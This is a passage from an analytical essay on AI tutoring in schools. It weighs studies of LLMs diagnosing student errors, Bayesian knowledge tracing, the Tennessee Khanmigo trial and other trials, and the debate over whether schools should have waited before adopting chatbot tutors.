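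But another condition, which Bailey did not mention, helps his case. When GPT-4 had to make the three decisions itself before replying, it scored 1.02, about the same as with the experts' decisions. Much of what it had lacked, then, was an instruction to consider the error first. The older GPT-3.5 gained nothing from making its own decisions. The diagnosis was also coarse. The categories include guessing, misreading the question, a careless slip, and having the right idea but not quite getting there. They describe how well a child understands without naming what the child has misunderstood.

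The raters in Bridge were teachers, and no student saw the replies. A follow-up with the same conversations has a similar limit. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave 320 of the excerpts and the experts' replies to GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. GPT-4o scored replies written with this guidance about a quarter of a point higher on a ten-point scale than replies written with the teachers' own three-step framework. The gain was clearest in how caring the replies sounded, and the gain in usefulness was small enough to be chance, so the study provides little evidence on whether a chatbot can diagnose a student's thinking.

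Lee and colleagues tested more directly whether a diagnosis helps. Their five small models tutored simulated students, played by another LLM told to hold a particular misconception. Some tutors received the correct diagnosis, some a deliberately wrong one of the same general type, and some none. Afterwards, the simulated students solved a new problem 77 percent of the time with the correct diagnosis, 81 percent with the wrong one and 79 percent with none. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Without tutoring, the simulated students solved it less than 7 percent of the time.

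Generic help worked just as well, which seems to refute Riley's claim that tutoring depends on diagnosis. But the result may only show that small models don't use the diagnosis, or that an LLM simulating a confused student recovers after any sensible explanation, which a real 13-year-old may not do. I put more weight on Bridge, where bad decisions did make the replies worse.

### Student models without theory of mind

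Tutoring software was keeping track of students long before LLMs, and nobody needed to suppose that it had theory of mind. In his half of the forum with Bailey, Warner says the designers of such software start by mapping the concepts to be learned and how they relate, then use diagnostic questions. This gives the software a student model, a representation of what a particular student knows and gets wrong. Bailey and Warner disagree about whether chatbots will improve on this approach.

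A standard way to maintain a student model is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s. For each skill, the software stores a probability that the student has mastered it, and revises that probability after every answer. The calculation allows for slips by students who know the skill and correct guesses by those who don't.

Suppose the software starts with a 0.4 probability that a student can add fractions. It assumes that a student who has the skill slips 10 percent of the time, and that one who lacks it guesses correctly 20 percent of the time. The student gets one question right. There are two ways this could have happened:

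- The student has the skill and did not slip: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.
- The student lacks the skill and guessed: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

The new probability of mastery is the first number divided by the sum of both, 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. A second right answer would raise it to about 0.93. The full method also raises the probability slightly after each question, to allow for the chance that the student has just learned the skill.

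If the first answer had been wrong, the probability would have dropped from 0.4 to about 0.08, whether the student had added the numerators and denominators or miscopied a number. The model estimates whether a student has a skill but not why the student made a mistake, which Riley thinks is what a teacher most needs to know. The model would also count the lucky −3 from the faulty subtraction rule as evidence of mastery.

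Other old software did look for the reasons behind wrong answers. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described programs that treated children's subtraction errors as the result of correctly following a faulty procedure. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 25 to 52 − 37, and will make a predictable mistake on the next such problem. With a catalogue of faulty procedures and a way to match them to answers, a program can diagnose the error without a theory of mind. Riley therefore needs a further argument to show that software lacking a theory of mind cannot diagnose a student's errors.

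### Memory, speech and images

Bailey's main reply to critics such as Riley is that they are judging an early version. In Bailey and Warner, he argues that critics who say a chatbot fails to understand a student or build on earlier learning ignore how fast the models are changing. He predicts that AI tutors will have larger memories, read a student's previous work, and see and hear the student. If the student sounds frustrated, he expects them to adjust their tone as well as their explanation.

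This is a good reply to much of Riley's case. Some of what a human tutor knows about a student comes from months of working together and from watching the student's face and pencil. An LLM that receives only a few typed lines lacks this information, a disadvantage that has nothing to do with theory of mind. Cohn and colleagues say that the transcripts in their own study left out tone of voice, written work and what was on the screen, and that this may explain some of the disagreement over diagnoses.

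Khan Academy has since tested the part about memory. Between October 2025 and April 2026, it compared versions of Khanmigo by measuring whether students got the next problem on the same skill right without help. Adding a summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers improved this by 3.4 percent across 608,000 tutoring conversations. Pointing out prerequisite skills the student hadn't mastered and offering a short review improved it by 2.7 percent.

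Information about the student does help, as Bailey predicted, but the gains are modest and concern only the next problem. The useful information was the kind that older software already kept. Giving the model the full session log made no measurable difference at first. After Khan Academy put the log into plain text and extended it to the previous 24 hours, students engaged more actively with the tutor, but Khan Academy reported no gain in correct answers from this change.

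More context can even make a model's judgments worse. Lee and colleagues had their small models judge student answers from a set in which three-quarters were correct. The models marked 56 percent of the answers as wrong when given only the final response, and 80 percent when given the whole conversation. A student with a correct step would have been wrongly doubted, as Riley was.

Speech and image features have taken longer to arrive than memory. For the 2026 school year, Khan Academy added features, built with Google's Gemini models, that help students work through mathematics and science problems visually, according to Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice*. The diagnosis studies so far have relied on text, so they don't show whether an LLM diagnoses a student's work better when given images of it.

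### Results that would settle it

In Education Next, Riley ties theory of mind to the practical job of understanding students' mistakes, and researchers can test whether an LLM understands a mistake by asking it to predict the student's next answer. A student who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 by adding the numerators and the denominators should answer 2/9 to 1/4 + 1/5, but there is no reason to expect that answer from a student who merely miscopied a number. If Riley instead means that an LLM has no inner grasp of another mind, no test score could prove him wrong, but it would also be unclear why a school should care.

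Riley's argument would be much weaker if LLMs could predict real students' next wrong answers as well as the students' own teachers can, and could also flag when there is too little evidence to make a prediction. He would have more support if the best models still did clearly worse than teachers after receiving the same written work, speech and history. In the results so far, LLMs perform at a level close to that of people who read a transcript of a stranger's lesson, which is a lower standard than matching a teacher who knows the child.

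Testing Riley's claim that tutoring requires diagnosis would require an experiment with real students. Some would get a tutor that acts on an accurate diagnosis, and others would get the same tutor without one. If the first group learned more, Riley would be right about what good tutoring takes, though he would still be wrong about chatbots if the LLM had made the diagnosis. If both groups learned equally well, his objection about theory of mind would lose most of its practical importance.

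## Do AI tutors improve learning, and should schools have waited?

Riley wrote in April 2024 that there was "zero rigorous evidence" that AI tutors improve learning at scale. He was right at the time, though the words "at scale" matter, because researchers were starting to report encouraging experiments. Bailey listed several (Bailey and Warner). Harvard undergraduates learned about twice as much from an AI tutor built for their physics course as from a well-run class, but the comparison covered only two lessons and the test came straight afterwards. (Bailey appears to list this study as two.) In Ghana, pupils who spent an hour a week with Rori, a mathematics chatbot on WhatsApp, gained about 0.36 standard deviations at a cost of $5 each. Neither experiment showed what happens when an ordinary American school gives its students a chatbot for a year or two.

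### The Tennessee trial

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year experiment in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They believe it is the largest and longest test of an AI tutor in public schools. The district puts students who are behind in mathematics into a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades. In those grades, students in the session worked on Khan Academy exercises matched to their latest test scores, with Khanmigo available in one click and set up to withhold answers. The other grades continued as before.

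Teachers in 14 of the 18 schools used practice programs such as Waggle or IXL in at least some of these sessions. So the trial compares Khan Academy plus Khanmigo with the district's usual mix of remedial work. No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year than the others, and 0.08 in the second year, when they practised more. A gain of 0.08 would lift a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The first year's gain, 0.02, was too small to distinguish from zero, and the combined result for both years is of borderline statistical significance. Oreopoulos and Low are still waiting for scores from Tennessee's annual test. Those scores will be a useful check because Khan Academy uses MAP scores to pick each student's exercises, and the researchers also used MAP to measure the gains.

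In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers a larger figure, 0.14. By the end of the trial, about two in five students in the chosen grades had left the remedial sessions, mostly because they had caught up, but they still counted in the averages. To estimate the effect on participating students, the researchers divided the second-year gain by the share of time students spent in the programme, roughly 0.6. This method assumes that students who left kept no benefit from their earlier practice, so 0.14 is too high if they kept some.

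Khan describes the figure as a comparison of students who stayed all year, which the researchers took care to avoid. Students left when they improved, so counting only those who stayed would have excluded the students the programme had helped most. Khan is more convincing when he says that it is harder to outperform other software than to outperform no software at all.

The licence cost about $15 per student per year, a tiny fraction of the price of intensive human tutoring, which produces larger gains.

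### How much Khanmigo contributed

Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gains mainly to structured practice. An hour of practice in Tennessee raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. They compare this with earlier research on Khan Academy without AI, in which Taryn Eames and colleagues estimated gains of about 0.005 per hour on average, and nearly 0.009 in classrooms that used the time most efficiently.

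That comparison was not randomized. Eames and colleagues relied on differences in how much classrooms practised. Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* defends this kind of research. It argues that teachers change how much they use the site for reasons that do not themselves drive test scores, such as new school policies or training. Even if this is right, the Tennessee estimate is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from about zero to 0.015 per hour, so Khanmigo may have added nothing or a fair amount.

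The records of what students did are more persuasive. Using data from the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 students' messages to Khanmigo with a log of about 100,000 exercise sessions. Each session ran from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. 96 percent of the students wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of the days they practised and in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

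About 39 percent of the messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24 percent were clicks on ready-made prompts. Another 13 percent were minimal replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9 percent were unrelated to the exercise. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low point out that the bare answers are hard to interpret, because a tutor that asks questions invites short replies.

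They also looked for a link between use and results among the students who had Khanmigo. Those who mastered more skills each week gained more, but once the researchers accounted for this, the number of chats made no difference. This is consistent with the earlier evidence but only suggestive, because keen students may both practise more and learn more for other reasons.

Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, concludes that the tutor "didn't add anything", a stronger conclusion than the trial supports. She also writes that students largely stopped using Khanmigo once it refused to give answers. But in the second year, students still in the remedial programme held steady at about 2.6 chats a week, even as they practised more.

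### Trials that point other ways

Chatbots have had larger effects elsewhere, both good and bad. In a Turkish high school, nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. According to Bailey, access improved their practice scores by 48 to 127 percent, depending on the version. When the researchers took the chatbot away, students who had used the unrestricted version scored 17 percent worse on an exam than students who had never had access to a chatbot. A version with safeguards, which guided students instead of solving problems for them, largely avoided this harm. These results support both Riley's warning about tools that do the thinking for students and Khan Academy's decision to build a tutor that withholds answers.

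Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial that Google DeepMind and Eedi ran in five British secondary schools. When a student's answer revealed a misconception, Eedi's platform opened a chat with a tutor, so students did not have to ask for help. In some sessions, chosen at random, a human wrote the messages, and in the others an AI drafted them for an expert tutor to check. Students did at least as well with the AI's drafts. Because a person checked every message, the trial does not show how the AI would have done alone.

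Riley's 2024 claim still largely held for American schools in September 2026. Susanna Loeb, who runs a tutoring research centre at Stanford, said in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) that there was still no solid research showing that AI tutoring can work at scale in the United States. Researchers at her centre had struggled to get students to use a reading tutor they were testing. Schools were supposed to give students two 30-minute sessions a week, but in one district students averaged about two minutes a week alone and three with a human tutor's support, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026).

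### Khan's "non-event" and the redesign

Khan had reached a similar view of Khanmigo before the Tennessee results came out. In an April 2026 interview with Chalkbeat, which also appears on WSB-TV as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he called it "a non-event" for many students. He compared the chatbot to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over. Some will, he said, but most won't. He now sees AI as "part of the solution" and thinks investing in "the human systems" would make the biggest difference.

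Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher at an Indiana high school that adopted Khanmigo early, told Chalkbeat that her students found it frustrating. It sometimes made mistakes, and it would not give them the answer. She has stopped using it. Her superintendent, Peggy Buffington, was more positive, saying students had become much better at asking it questions and could get homework help at home.

Riley and others took the "non-event" remark to mean that Khan had changed his mind. Khan replied in his note on Khanmigo's first chapter that only the first version had fallen short, and that he had never said AI tutoring had failed. He added that with students who engaged, Khanmigo probed their reasoning and "behaved like a human tutor", but he gave no figures.

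In the redesigned version, Khanmigo is part of the exercise. It says little if a student asks for help before trying a problem, but it appears automatically after a wrong answer and offers to work through the problem. It also prompts students to explain how they got their answers. Khan told Barshay that he plans to count answers corrected with Khanmigo's help towards the number a student needs to get right. That would give students a reason to open the chat, though some would probably click through it for the credit. Khan Academy planned to give all its partner districts the new version in summer 2026, after the Tennessee trial ended.

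Khan Academy began opening the chat window automatically in January 2026, during the trial, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable increase in messages. A short experiment in the same district had more encouraging results. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues built their own practice program, in which a chatbot appeared without students asking for it. Students with the chatbot worked more slowly but more accurately, and Chalkbeat reports that they did slightly better on similar problems without AI a week later. That later gain was only marginally significant and appeared mainly when students had to get several answers right in a row before moving on.

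### Why students did not ask

Dan Meyer had predicted low use, arguing that most students need a human relationship. In April 2026, he wrote a mock obituary for the product, *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*. He asked why a tool of such obvious value had to become pushier every year, going from a small icon in the corner to a chatbot that was always on. He also rejected DiCerbo's explanation that students are not good at asking questions. Children are among the most inquisitive beings on earth, he wrote, so it seems more likely that chatbots are bad at inviting and answering questions.

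In a comment that appears with Meyer's post, a full-time math tutor estimated that only 20 percent of the job is teaching math. The rest is building confidence and remembering to ask about the novel a student is writing or the language test they have been studying for all year. Oreopoulos and Low similarly suggest that human attention may be the key ingredient in personalized learning.

The trial also fits Riley's point about effort, though less well. Students averaged about 30 minutes of practice a week because the school set aside the time and an adult supervised it. Nobody made them discuss their mistakes, and they mostly didn't. Riley would expect roughly this from a patient teacher who does not push, and Khan himself had warned of it in 2024. But a student who gets a problem wrong and tries again alone is still thinking, and students could also have turned to the teacher in the room.

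The trial does not test Riley's claim about theory of mind. Students may have ignored a tutor that would have understood them, or Khanmigo may have misread them early on and they learned not to bother. The records include 9,362 exercise sessions in which a student made a mistake and wrote to Khanmigo. Someone could check how often it identified what had gone wrong, but Oreopoulos and Low classified only the students' messages.

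### Whether schools should have waited

Riley defended delay by comparing AI tutors to drugs. He told The 74 in July 2024 that we don't let people invent a drug and release it to see what happens, and that the effects of social media and smartphones took years to become clear. But he thought AI was changing too fast for traditional research, and he did not demand the equivalent of drug trials. He thought schools needed a quicker way to learn whether the tools were doing good or harm.

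Two weeks later, Riley (2024) took a harder line in *AI is not doomed to fail in education*, an open letter to Robin Lake, who directs the Center on Reinventing Public Education. He wrote that schools should not use LLMs to tutor children "at present, and probably not ever", and that he was "not sure how much we even need" the empirical evidence, given the known limits of LLMs. This weakens the comparison with medicine, because people who ask for a drug trial normally accept that the drug might pass. By October 2026, in *The future of education isn’t here*, Riley (2026) wanted to "smash" the whole effort to replace human teachers with technology.

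His earlier position is easier to defend, partly because the evidence that companies offer schools can be misleading. Meyer cites a 2022 study in which Khan Academy's strongest result, 0.26 standard deviations, appeared only after the researchers excluded the 95 percent of students who had used it least. Utah's evaluation of Amira, an AI reading tutor, had a similar problem. Struggling readers who used it did better than similar children who did not, but only 249 of 8,036 had used it for the recommended time. The few students who follow such a programme fully might well have improved without it. Randomly assigning whole grades, as in Tennessee, avoids this problem.

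Bailey thinks moving slowly is the greater risk, and he wants "more, not less, experimentation with AI tutors". When he wrote, American students had recovered only about a third of the math learning they lost during the pandemic. Human tutoring programs had struggled to repeat their early successes as they expanded, and they often missed the students who needed them most. He adds that teachers already take lesson materials of doubtful quality from sites such as Pinterest, so schools shouldn't hold AI to a standard their current methods don't meet.

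If the Tennessee district had waited and bought Khan Academy's exercises without the chatbot, its students would probably have gained about as much. Khan told Barshay that he does not regret releasing Khanmigo before he knew whether it worked, because the early release did "no harm" and taught his organisation how to improve it. The Tennessee scores show no sign of harm, but students used the tutor too little for this to be much reassurance. Researchers also had to put an AI tutor in real classrooms to learn how students behave with one.

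But 18 schools were enough to learn that. Meanwhile, a foundation had committed $2 million to help Palm Beach County schools buy Khanmigo licences, and Indiana offered its schools state money for it. Riley's advice to slow down looks right for purchases on that scale, but it also seems right to experiment, as Bailey urged, with trials like the one in Tennessee. Some legislators have become more cautious. North Carolina lawmakers originally proposed $10 million for Khanmigo, but the state's 2027 budget includes $500,000.

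### Which students would lose

Both sides say they are protecting disadvantaged students. Khan argues that families with money will always find good tutoring, so a school that bans AI is putting up "a velvet rope disguised as caution tape". Riley fears that AI will make the gap between privileged students and those who have fallen behind much wider. Students who are behind find thinking hardest, he argues, so they have the most to gain, in the short run, from a machine that does it for them. He told The 74 that children of privilege mostly enjoy learning and will avoid giving that work to AI.

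Khan's argument assumes that students without a tutor will use an AI tutor if their school provides one. The students in Tennessee were all behind in mathematics and had free access to one during supervised lessons, but they mostly didn't use it. Khan also compares the chatbot with having no help, whereas these students already had a daily small-group session.

Riley's argument assumes that keeping AI tutors out of schools will reduce offloading. In September 2026, Education Week reported that New York City had announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. Such rules can keep chatbots out of lessons, but students can still ask ChatGPT for answers at home. If the rules also cover tutors like Khanmigo, schools lose the kind of chatbot that caused little or no harm in Turkey, while students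 can still use the kind that caused harm there.

Some evidence supports Riley's fear of a wider gap, but not his reason for it. Eames and colleagues found that weaker students gained less from each hour on Khan Academy, even without AI. Musall noticed that a few of her most advanced students used AI to learn new topics, while more of her students used it to find answers. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference between weaker and stronger students. However, everyone in their trial had started out behind, and it could have detected only a large difference.
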